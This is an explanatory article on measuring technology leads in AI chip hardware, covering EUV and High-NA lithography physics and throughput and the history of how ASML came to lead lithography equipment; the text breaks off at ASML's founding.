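# Technology leads in chip hardware and Europe's position in lithography equipment

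## What a lead in chip hardware is and how it is measured

A lead in chip hardware is the time by which one firm or country is ahead of another in designing, making or obtaining advanced computer chips. For example, a chipmaker that starts mass-producing a certain kind of chip in 2025 has a three-year lead over a rival that starts in 2028. Such leads matter for artificial intelligence because developers train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make those chips or the machines that print them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced printing machines. This gives Europe a strong position near the start of the supply chain, whose later stages are mostly in East Asia and the United States.

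### Two meanings of "lead time"

In the chip industry, "lead time" usually means the wait between ordering something and receiving it. When ASML writes in its 2025 annual report that lead times for components have increased, it means that parts now take longer to arrive. "Delivery time" is a clearer name for this wait because it avoids confusion with a lead over a rival.

Equipment delivery times can affect how long a technology lead lasts. In October 2026, customers were already asking ASML about orders for 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). A day later, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that the company's planned capacity for those two years would not fully meet demand. A chipmaker that decides today to catch up with the leaders has to wait behind earlier orders,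 so a long delivery time can extend a lead even if the leaders' technology has not improved. It can also hold back a leader that ordered too little equipment.

### From the mirror to the model

The supply chain starts in Germany with Carl Zeiss SMT, the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines. ASML warns investors that if it lost this supply for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Heise's *Lithography systems* names a second German company, Trumpf, among the suppliers that limit how fast ASML can raise its output. ASML assembles the parts into scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns with light, and sells them to chipmakers.

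Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, and each copy is called a die. The factory, or fab, builds all the dies together, one layer at a time. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, prints the pattern in a scanner, develops the resist, and etches away whatever the resist leaves exposed. According to ASML, turning a silicon wafer into a finished chip takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

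Some dies fail during manufacturing, and the share that work is called the yield. A wafer with room for 60 large dies gives 30 good chips at a yield of 50% and 48 at a yield of 80%, for the same time on the same machines. A node is a generation of the whole manufacturing process. Node names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now only labels, so two companies' "5 nm" chips can differ.

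TSMC in Taiwan is the main maker of advanced processors. It is a foundry, which means that it makes chips that other companies design. Customers that own no fabs are called "fabless". Intel and Samsung both design and make chips. Memory chips come from separate fabs, and memory accounted for half of ASML's revenue in the results that Heise covered in 2026. The kind of memory that matters most for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Its best-known maker is SK Hynix of South Korea, which competes with Samsung and the American company Micron. The next stage, packaging, joins the processor to its memory stacks on a common base so that data can pass quickly between them. TSMC does much of this work as well.

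The finished product is an accelerator, a chip built for training or running AI models. *Machine learning hardware*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers more than 180 accelerators, including graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The dominant designer is Nvidia, an American fabless company. Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC manufactures it, and Nvidia then sells it. Huawei designs accelerators in China and, like Nvidia, sells them mainly to other companies, whereas Google and Amazon build theirs mostly for their own work and to rent out through their cloud services. A single large data centre holds tens of thousands of accelerators. American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google run many of the biggest data centres, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train their models and serve them to users.

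A lead in chips is only meaningful for a specific stage of this chain, because a country can be far ahead at one stage and absent from the next. The Netherlands, for example, leads the world in scanners but has no fab that makes leading-edge processors.

### Three clocks

Technology also changes much faster at some stages than at others, so a two-year lead is large at one stage and almost nothing at another.

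Accelerators change fastest. NVIDIA (2026) referred to its "annual cadence" when it launched its Rubin platform in January 2026, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) lists plans for Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), Nvidia releases a new architecture every couple of years and updates the family in between. A competitor two years behind Nvidia is therefore about one architecture behind.

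A new full node arrives every two to three years. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, and its next full node, A14, is due in 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC's next-gen A14 (1.4nm) process node is 'progressing smoothly'*. Between full nodes, the company sells improved versions of its current node. These follow their own two-year cycle, according to TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*.

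Lithography is far slower. ASML introduced its platform for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines, in 2013. It shipped the first system meant for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The next generation, High-NA EUV, has optics that collect a wider cone of light and so print finer lines, and ASML expects it to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027. That is nine years from one production start to the next, for a company that already had the light source, the suppliers and the customers. A newcomer would have to build up all of these first. (Within a generation ASML moves faster: its newest standard EUV scanner handles 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it.)

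The length of a lead depends on which milestones are compared. EUV can be dated from 2013, when the first platform appeared, or from 2018, when the first machine for mass production did. The dates for TSMC's A16 process, a relative of 2 nm for data-centre chips, also differ by milestone. A TSMC manager quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* said that A16 would be ready for production in 2026, but that volume production would begin in 2027 because the ramp depends on customers. Comparing one company's announcement with another's mass production can therefore create or erase a year of lead in nodes, and five years in lithography. The comparison has to use the same milestone for both sides, ideally at a similar yield.

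### From a performance gap to a gap in years

Dates work when both parties pass the same milestone. Often they don't. The follower has a chip that the leader never made, and the only thing left to compare is how good the two chips are. To turn that into time, suppose the leader's chips improve by a factor *g* every year, and the leader's chip is now *R* times as good as the follower's. The leader stood where the follower now stands *T* years ago, where

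*g*^*T* = *R*, and therefore *T* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any other base gives the same result. If a leader is four times better (*R* = 4) in a technology that doubles every year (*g* = 2), then *T* = 1.386 / 0.693 = 2 years. The same answer follows without logarithms, because the leader has doubled twice since it was at the follower's level and each doubling took a year.

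*R* is fairly easy to find. The trouble is *g*. A recent measurement comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which adds up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by the money that buyers spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025 this ratio rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. An older estimate by Epoch AI had leading chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, while their raw number of operations per second grew by only about 20%. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, doubled only every four years in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. A fourfold gap then looks like this:

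| What one compares | Growth per year | Years behind when *R* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, as in the example | 100% | 2.0 |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 3.5 |
| Cost-effectiveness of leading chips, older estimate | 30% | 5.3 |
| Raw operations per second, older estimate | 20% | 7.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19% | 8.0 |

The same ratio can therefore mean a lead of two years or eight. Even within the 49% row, the confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 4.5 years. A claim to be three years ahead that gives neither a measure nor a growth rate is close to meaningless.

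Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A follower at *R* = 4 would be 24 years behind at the slower rate and two years behind at the faster one. Neither number is much use by itself, so *g* has to be averaged over several product generations, and three years of data are barely enough for that.

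Still, the average growth rate gives a reasonably accurate estimate in a case where the answer is known. In early 2023, Nvidia's H100 delivered 0.80 units of performance per dollar on Epoch's scale. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivered 2.30 when it first appeared in the data, in the second quarter of 2025. *R* is therefore about 2.9, which equals 2.6 years of growth at 49% a year. The actual gap is two and a quarter years or slightly more, because the H100 was already on sale when the data begin. This is a weak test, because the growth rate comes from the same chips.

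### What the formula leaves out

Comparing chips by performance leaves out how many each side has. A follower whose chips are four times worse can match the leader's total computing power on paper by buying four times as many, if it can pay for the chips and electricity and get them all to work together. A follower can also match the leader's performance but make far fewer chips. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five of TSMC's 2 nm fabs were to ramp up towards mass production in 2026, with yields improving faster than they had at 3 nm. A rival that got a single pilot line to 2 nm in the same year would equal TSMC in performance but supply almost no customers.

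Comparing performance per dollar takes cost into account, but prices include profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on Epoch AI's scale and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.33, which the formula converts to a lead of 2.3 years for Google. However, Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU, so part of the calculated lead comes from Nvidia's relatively high profit margin. The performance figures are also peak values from specification sheets, and what a chip achieves in practice depends heavily on software, memory and networking. Comparing performance alone is no better, because a government may pay for chips made at a very low yield, and the follower would then appear to have nearly caught up.

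The last omission probably causes the most confusion. *T* is the time since the leader was at the follower's level, not the time the follower needs to catch up. If the follower also improves by a factor of *g* each year, after *T* years it will have reached only the level the leader has today. If it improves by a smaller factor *h*, reaching that level takes ln *R* / ln *h* years. With *R* = 4 and *h* = 1.5, this is 3.4 years instead of two.

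If the leader improves by a factor of *g* a year and the follower by a factor of *h*, the ratio between them grows by a factor of *g*/*h* every year. The lead measured in years grows by 1 − ln *h* / ln *g* per year, here about 0.4, so after three years the original two-year lead has become 3.2 years. If the follower stops improving altogether (*h* = 1), it falls behind by a full year every year. To catch up, it has to improve faster than the leader, and a small advantage in speed closes the gap slowly. A follower that improves by a factor of 2.5 a year while the leader doubles needs more than six years to close a two-year gap.

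Lithography is one of the more likely reasons for *h* to fall. A designer can keep improving its chips on an old node for some time by using better circuits and arithmetic with fewer bits per number. But to fit more transistors into the same area, the fab must either use a scanner that prints finer lines or print each dense layer in several passes on its existing scanner.

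## How a lithography machine prints a chip layer

A scanner is essentially a projector. Light passes through or bounces off a mask, also called a reticle, which is a plate that carries the pattern of one chip layer. The optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until the wafer is full, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. An advanced processor has dozens of layers, and each needs at least one mask.

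### One exposure, step by step

A machine next to the scanner spins liquid resist onto the wafer, where it dries to a thin, even film. A robot then places the wafer on one of the scanner's two moving tables, called wafer stages. While one wafer lies under the optics, sensors measure the next one on the other stage. They locate marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the wafer's surface. Heat and etching have slightly stretched and bent the wafer since the previous layer, so software calculates how to shift, rotate and scale the new image to fit the existing pattern.

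The pattern on a standard mask measures 104 by 132 millimetres. The optics shrink it by a factor of four in each direction, to a field of 26 by 33 millimetres on the wafer. The scanner illuminates only a narrow strip of the field at a time and sweeps the mask and the wafer through the light in step. In the High-NA optics that Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) presented for Zeiss, the strip is 26 millimetres long and 1.6 millimetres wide. With fourfold reduction, the mask has to travel four times as fast as the wafer.

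By area alone, a 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 80 full fields. At 220 wafers an hour, the scanner has 16 seconds for each wafer. That leaves a fifth of a second per field, including the time to change direction and swap wafers.

The light changes the chemistry of the resist. In most resists it releases an acid, and when the fab bakes the wafer, the acid spreads the reaction, so a few particles of light alter many molecules. A liquid developer then washes away the exposed resist (or, with some resists, the unexposed part). After the etch, the fab may fire ions into the wafer to tune its electrical properties, and then it strips off the remaining resist. Lithography is the only one of these steps that treats each chip on the wafer individually, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, so it is the natural place to correct errors from the other steps.

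### How fine a line the light can print

Engineers usually measure fineness by the half-pitch. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is therefore the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print is

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, the measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

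That limit follows from diffraction. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. If the pitch on the wafer is *p*, the sines of two neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/*p*. One beam alone would light the wafer evenly, so the optics have to collect at least two to print the lines. The sines of those two beams' angles can differ by at most 2 × NA, when the beams enter at opposite edges of the optics. The smallest pitch is therefore *p* = λ / (2 × NA), and half of that is 0.25 × λ / NA. Any finer pattern blurs into uniform grey. To get close to the limit, engineers light the mask at a slant from two sides instead of head-on.

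In air or a vacuum, NA cannot exceed 1. Immersion scanners reach 1.35 because they keep a film of water, which has a higher refractive index than air, between the lens and the wafer. Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven*, a trade directory entry that reproduces ASML's specifications, lists a resolution of 38 nanometres or finer for such a machine. The table compares the specified half-pitch of each type of scanner with its theoretical limit.

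| Scanner | λ (nm) | NA | Limit at *k*₁ = 0.25 (nm) | Specified half-pitch (nm) | *k*₁ at that half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 35.7 | 38 | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10.2 | 13 | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 | 8 | 0.33 |

For immersion, the calculation is 0.266 × 193 / 1.35 = 38 nanometres. Immersion scanners already work within about 6% of their limit, so better masks and resists can improve their resolution by almost nothing. EUV has more room to improve, but *High-NA EUV imaging* (Bilski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a low-NA scanner can never get below 10 nanometres in one exposure.

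The move from immersion to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14, but lines became only about three times finer because the numerical aperture fell to a quarter of its former value and *k*₁ rose. Low-NA EUV's resolution of 13 nanometres is still far coarser than the names of the nodes it serves suggest. ASML sells its current low-NA scanner, the NXE:3800E, for making "2 nm" processors.

A wider cone of light goes out of focus sooner above and below the ideal plane. *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, gives the depth of focus as *k*₂ × λ / NA², where *k*₂ is another process factor. With the same *k*₂, raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the depth of focus by a factor of 2.8, so the wafer has to be flatter, the resist thinner and the height map more accurate. For a given line width, a shorter wavelength leaves more depth of focus than a larger aperture does,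 which is one argument for the long and expensive change to EUV.

### Light from tin droplets

Neither lamps nor lasers directly produce suitable light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML's source fires a powerful carbon dioxide laser at tiny droplets of molten tin as they fly through a near-vacuum. An early pulse flattens each droplet, and the main pulse turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. The latest commercial sources repeat this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

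It took years to make the light source powerful enough. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, had a one-watt source, which was enough for chipmakers to experiment but far too weak for production. In 2018 the company reached 250 watts, which allowed 125 wafers an hour. TechSpot puts current sources at about 600 watts. Splashes from the tin droplets can also contaminate the optics, which heise online's *EUV Lithography* names as one reason EUV took so long to be ready for production.

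In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source. It raised the rate to 100,000 droplets a second and, according to heise online, hit each droplet with three pulses, two to shape it and one to heat it. TechSpot expects machines with such sources to process more than 330 wafers an hour before 2030, while van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, puts the eventual figure at 400 to 500. ASML expects a commercial version to take "some time".

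### Ten mirrors in a vacuum

Most materials, including air, absorb EUV light, as *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) explains. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and glass lenses cannot be used. Even a transparent lens would hardly bend the light, because the refractive index of materials at this wavelength is close to 1.

Mirrors work, but only if they are elaborate. Zeiss builds them from more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a small part of the light. When a pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or roughly 7 nanometres, the reflections are in step and add up. Even then, the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, and this figure drops steeply if the light arrives at too much of a slant.

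There are about ten such reflections between the source and the wafer. The High-NA illuminator, the part that shapes the light before it reaches the mask, consists of two mirrors with many small facets and one relay mirror in *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025). The mask is a mirror too. The projection optics that follow it have six more in the designs that *The method of solving initial structure by Seidel aberration theory* (2022) works out. If each of the ten reflects 70%, the share of light that survives is

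0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or just under 3%.

Because the losses multiply, small improvements are valuable. Mirrors that reflected 71% of the light instead of 70% would deliver 15% more to the wafer, and removing one mirror would deliver 43% more. Van Schoot and colleagues list an illuminator with one fewer mirror among the future improvements to High-NA.

Very little of the source's light reaches the resist. ASML rates the NXE:3800E at 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre of resist, or 21 joules per wafer. At 220 wafers an hour, the resist receives an average of 1.3 watts from a source of around 600 watts. Losses at the ten mirrors alone would leave about 17 watts, so there must be other large losses, for instance in filters and while the stages turn round. Much of the lost light heats the mirrors, which then distort the image slightly. ASML lists better control of this heating among the improvements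 in *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*.

### Overlay, dose, throughput and availability

Fine resolution is not enough for mass production. Four other quantities decide whether a fab can use a scanner to make chips in volume.

**Overlay** is the error in position between a new layer and the layer beneath it. Manufacturers usually quote it for layers exposed by two different machines of the same type, because a fab cannot reserve one scanner for each wafer. Van Gerven, in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, puts this figure at 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E and 1.1 for its predecessor. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so 0.9 nanometres is the width of four or five atoms. Overlay errors and line-width errors together shift the edges of a feature, and if a vertical contact misses the line it should touch, the whole chip can fail.

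**Dose** is the energy of the light that reaches each unit area of resist. A low dose leaves ragged edges because light arrives as individual photons, at random. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon at 193 nanometres, so the same dose contains far fewer of them. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, only about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, against nearly 300 in an immersion scanner. Bilski and colleagues give the resulting variation in feature size as proportional to

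(1 / contrast) × √(photon energy / dose).

Halving the variation therefore takes four times the dose, or twice the contrast. Van Schoot and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the effect of higher contrast. On a research tool at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they printed contact holes with a half-pitch of 16 nanometres, first with light that imitated a low-NA scanner and then with light that imitated a High-NA one. The variation fell from 4.36 to 3.15 nanometres, even though the dose also fell, from 63.0 to 57.5 millijoules per square centimetre. The number of defects in the microscope image fell from seven to zero.

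Both doses in that experiment are about twice the dose at which ASML rates the NXE:3800E. A higher dose reduces **throughput**, the number of wafers that a scanner exposes in an hour. Environmental Expert lists an older machine, the NXE:3400C, at 170 or more wafers an hour with a dose of 20 millijoules. The next model is rated at 160 wafers an hour with a dose of 30 millijoules, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* puts its output 15% to 20% above the NXE:3400C's at that dose. This implies that the NXE:3400C exposes about 135 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules, about a fifth fewer than at 20.

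Throughput figures for different scanners are comparable only at the same dose. The NXE:3800E started at 195 wafers an hour in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and reached its full specification of 220 in 2025, at 30 millijoules. ASML specifies the current High-NA scanner, the EXE:5200B, at 175 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* gives the dose for that rating as 50 millijoules.

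**Availability** is the share of time a machine is ready to work. It was 84% across all High-NA scanners in July 2026, and ASML was aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). Raising availability from 84% to 90% would let the same machines print 7% more wafers.

Improving one of these quantities often makes another worse. A higher dose gives cleaner edges but slows the machine down. Faster stages expose more wafers but cause more vibration, which makes overlay harder to control. A rich fab could make up for slow or unreliable scanners by buying more, but this doesn't work for poor overlay, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each one ruins 1% of the chips, 0.99²⁰, or 82%, survive. If each layer ruins 3%, only 54%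 survive.

A lack of power held EUV lithography back for years after it could print small features. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) reports that ASML's pre-production machines brought the smallest feature down to 13 nanometres in 2010. EUV machines did not have enough power to process 125 wafers an hour until 2018.

### Printing one layer in several passes

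A fab can print patterns finer than its scanner's resolution by building them up in several passes. This technique, called multi-patterning, has two main forms.

The more direct way is to repeat the exposure and etching. An immersion scanner with a half-pitch of 38 nanometres can print lines at a pitch of 76 nanometres. To get lines every 38 nanometres, the fab prints every second line and etches it into a hard layer underneath. It then strips the resist, coats the wafer again, exposes a second mask with the pattern shifted by 38 nanometres, and etches the lines in between. Three rounds reduce the pitch to about 25 nanometres, a half-pitch of 12.7, so in theory three immersion exposures can match one low-NA EUV exposure.

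Spacer methods get the extra lines from a film instead of a second exposure. The fab prints a set of lines and deposits a thin, even film over their tops and sides. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides, then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the pitch. Doing this twice reduces a pitch of 76 nanometres to 19. The thickness of the film sets the width of the walls, and fabs can control film thickness very precisely.

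However, spacers produce only simple patterns. The walls all have the same width and form closed loops around the original lines. To turn them into a circuit, the fab has to cut the loops and remove unwanted pieces, which takes further masks and exposures. The cuts have to land accurately on lines much finer than the scanner can print.

Repeated exposures add alignment errors within a single layer. Suppose the fab aligns two exposures separately to the layer below, each with a typical error of 1 nanometre. If the errors are independent, the typical error between the two exposures is √2, or about 1.4 nanometres. In a pattern with 13-nanometre gaps, this shift makes one gap 14.4 nanometres wide and the next 11.6. Three exposures produce three such pairs, and the worst-aligned pair can determine whether the chip works. Temperature drift between exposures adds to the problem. In a statement that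 a user copied to the SemiWiki forum, Intel described the more stable wafer storage in the EXE:5200B as especially critical for layers with several exposures.

Each extra round also adds a mask, a coat of resist, a bake, an etch and another chance of a defect. Scanner time rises in proportion. Environmental Expert lists 295 wafers an hour for an immersion scanner, but with three exposures per layer it finishes 98 an hour, less than half the rate of an EUV scanner that needs one exposure. Fabs without EUV, especially in China, have to accept these drawbacks when making their most advanced chips.

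Low-NA EUV has reached the same point for the densest layers of the newest nodes. Intel found that High-NA could replace three low-NA exposures with one, according to Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*. At 220 wafers an hour, three exposures finish 73 wafers an hour. One High-NA exposure finishes 175 at the specified rate, or 135 at a lower rate that ASML quoted in September 2026. Against two low-NA exposures, which finish 110, the advantage is much smaller, and a higher price for the High-NA machine could cancel it. ASML's case for High-NA is therefore strongest where it saves two exposures or more. (These figures ignore the difference in rating dose, which favours High-NA, and the savings in masks and etching.)

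### Why High-NA prints half a field

The larger aperture causes a problem at the mask. With fourfold reduction, the numerical aperture at the mask is a quarter of that at the wafer, so it rises from 0.08 in a low-NA scanner to 0.14 in a High-NA one. This widens the cone of light. Because the mask is a mirror, the incoming and outgoing cones must not overlap, so the light has to strike at a larger angle from the perpendicular. Van Schoot and colleagues put the largest angle at about 18 degrees, compared with about 11 for low-NA. At 18 degrees, the mask's multilayer reflects very little light, and the raised parts of the mask pattern cast longer shadows.

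Shrinking the image by a factor of eight instead of four brings the angles back down. But the industry's masks are 6 inches square, so an eightfold reduction covers only a quarter of the usual field. Throughput would then fall below 100 wafers an hour unless other parts of the machine improved, according to van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues (2017), in *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond*.

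High-NA optics shrink the image eight times along the scan direction, where the angles of the light are a problem, but only four times across it, so the pattern on the mask looks stretched. The field on the wafer becomes 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual size, so a wafer needs about twice as many exposures. To keep up the speed, ASML had to make the wafer stage accelerate about twice as hard and the mask stage about four times as hard. The mirrors also have a hole in the middle, as in some telescopes, which keeps the angles on them small but blocks part of the light.

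The smaller field of a High-NA machine limits the size of a chip. It covers 429 square millimetres, compared with 858 for a full field. Many chips are far smaller than either, but designers of AI accelerators have used nearly the whole full field, because data moves faster and with less energy within one die than between two. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators join two dies in one package, but each die is also close to the full-field limit, so neither a Blackwell die nor the H100 die would fit into one High-NA exposure.

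Designers can respond by dividing the chip into dies of at most 429 square millimetres and connecting them in the package. Smaller dies have a better yield, since a single defect ruins less silicon, but the connections between them take up area and consume power.

The alternative is stitching, in which the scanner prints the two halves of a large die from separate masks and joins them on the wafer. Wires that cross the seam must meet within a small fraction of their width. In tests at imec, a Belgian research centre, van Schoot and colleagues used a low-NA scanner to join lines with a pitch as fine as 24 nanometres. Feature sizes varied more at the seam than elsewhere, and light reflecting from the border of one mask image can disturb the neighbouring image.

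Stitching probably reduces throughput as well. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports 135 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200B in what ASML calls AB mode, rising to 180 for a model due by the end of the decade, and more than 210 in AA mode. The letters most likely stand for mask images, with AB meaning two different halves that together make one field and AA meaning the same half-field printed repeatedly. If so, and if the 180 and 210 figures refer to the same machine, its output will be at least a seventh lower for large chips. The difference between modes would also help to explain why the EXE:5200B has a second rating of 175 wafers an hour, the rate at which it passed Intel's acceptance test in December 2025, with an overlay of 0.7 nanometres, according to van Gerven's *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA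 EUV scanner* (2025).

Intel already uses High-NA in production for some layers of its Panther Lake processors, earlier than ASML's annual report had suggested. Intel and ASML say these layers perform at least as well as comparable low-NA ones. But Panther Lake is a laptop processor that Intel assembles from several small dies, so it offers little evidence of how well High-NA will work for a die the size of the H100's.

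A larger mask would remove the problem. At eightfold reduction, a field 33 millimetres long needs a mask pattern 264 millimetres long, which is too long for a 6-inch mask but fits on one of 6 by 12 inches. ASML is working with Intel and others on such a format (ASML, 2026). Mask makers and their suppliers would need new equipment to produce, inspect and handle the larger masks. Until they have it, chipmakers that want to print a large die on High-NA must either stitch exposures together or split the chip.

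## How the lead in lithography passed to ASML

In 1990, ASML had less than 10% of the world market for lithography machines. Two Japanese camera makers, Nikon and Canon, had most of the rest. Nikon had taken first place from the American company GCA, which had taken it from Perkin-Elmer, also American. Leads in this industry rarely lasted much more than a decade. The companies that lost the lead had the best-selling machines and the most experience, so these advantages alone can't explain why ASML has kept its lead.

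### How earlier leaders fell

For *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark collected the research costs and sales of every product development project in the lithography equipment industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found that the machines changed generation four times and that a new entrant took the lead each time.

The earliest machines, contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap, which made the image less sharp but improved the yield. Scanning projection aligners used mirrors to project the image of the mask onto the wafer. Steppers projected the image through a lens onto one field of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and checked the alignment at each field.

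| Generation | Leader's share of sales to 1986 | Share of the preceding generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The last row is the least certain, because second-generation steppers were still new in 1986.

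In nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new generation. Henderson and Clark explain why it still lost its lead by distinguishing component knowledge, which is about parts such as the lens or the stage, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts affect one another. Once an industry settles on a design, firms divide their engineers by component and stop asking how the parts affect one another. An "architectural innovation" changes these interactions but not the principles behind the parts, so the leader sees it as a minor variation on its own product.

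Kasper Instruments, an American company, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. That year it also became the first to offer a machine that could print with a gap between the mask and the wafer, but customers rarely used this mode. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask and wafer during alignment. They touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel. A proximity aligner keeps them apart during exposure, so the mechanism has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height, and its accuracy depends on the parts around it. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. A team at Kasper examined Canon's new proximity aligner, which had a redesigned mechanism, and called it "merely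 a copy" of Kasper's machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

At first, GCA also dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy. Nikon had improved how the optics worked with the rest of the machine, and few of GCA's engineers were responsible for such interactions. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had earlier forecast correctly how each component of the stepper would progress, but they did not foresee what better lenses and better resists would achieve together.

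These cases are persuasive but weak as a test. Henderson and Clark chose lithography partly because it offered several examples of their idea, and they classified the changes after the leaders had lost their lead. They also acknowledge other causes, such as Kasper's problems with automatic alignment and volume manufacturing and its several changes of top management.

### Bottlenecks at suppliers and customers

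A toolmaker also depends on inventions by others. In *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, Adner and Kapoor (2008) studied nine generations of lithography between 1962 and 2005, with data on 33 firms. They separated the machine's parts, mainly the light source and the lens, from the mask and the resist, which the chipmaker has to add.

If the source or lens is hard to develop, the pioneer gains experience that rivals struggle to copy, so its advantage should grow. If the mask or resist is the hard part to develop, customers can't make full use of the machine even though it is ready. The pioneer then sells few machines and learns little from them, while its rivals have time to catch up.

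Adner and Kapoor measured these difficulties by counting one trade journal's articles about technical problems, up to five years after the first sale in each generation. Their regression supports both predictions. The table shows what its coefficients imply for a firm that enters a generation later than the pioneer. "Many" and "few" problems mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

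| | Few mask and resist problems | Many mask and resist problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Few source and lens problems** | 10% of share lost per year of delay | about 0% |
| **Many source and lens problems** | 27% | 19% |

A 27% loss would reduce a 20% market share to 14.6%. Incumbents from an earlier generation had only about half the share of otherwise comparable newcomers, which agrees with Henderson and Clark.

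Firms that made their own lenses did better on average, and this advantage grew as a generation matured. The coefficients imply a break-even point about five years after the first sale, although the estimated disadvantage before then is too uncertain to rely on. The article count is a rough measure, but it closely matched what industry experts said in interviews. More seriously, Adner and Kapoor had no measure of how difficult the machine itself was to design.

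### ASML's slow start

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, developed a stepper for its own use in the 1970s. ASM International, a much smaller Dutch maker of chip equipment, wanted to work with it. Philips was reluctant, and ASM International's chief executive, Arthur del Prado, won it over only by courting the Dutch government, according to van Duijn's *How the conception of ASML took some convincing*. The two companies set up ASM Lithography on 1 April 1984 to sell a Philips stepper, the PAS 2000 (van Duijn, 2024, *ASML's founding story*). ASML (2004) later admitted that this machine, whose stage ran on hydraulics, was "already largely technically obsolete" by the time it was produced.

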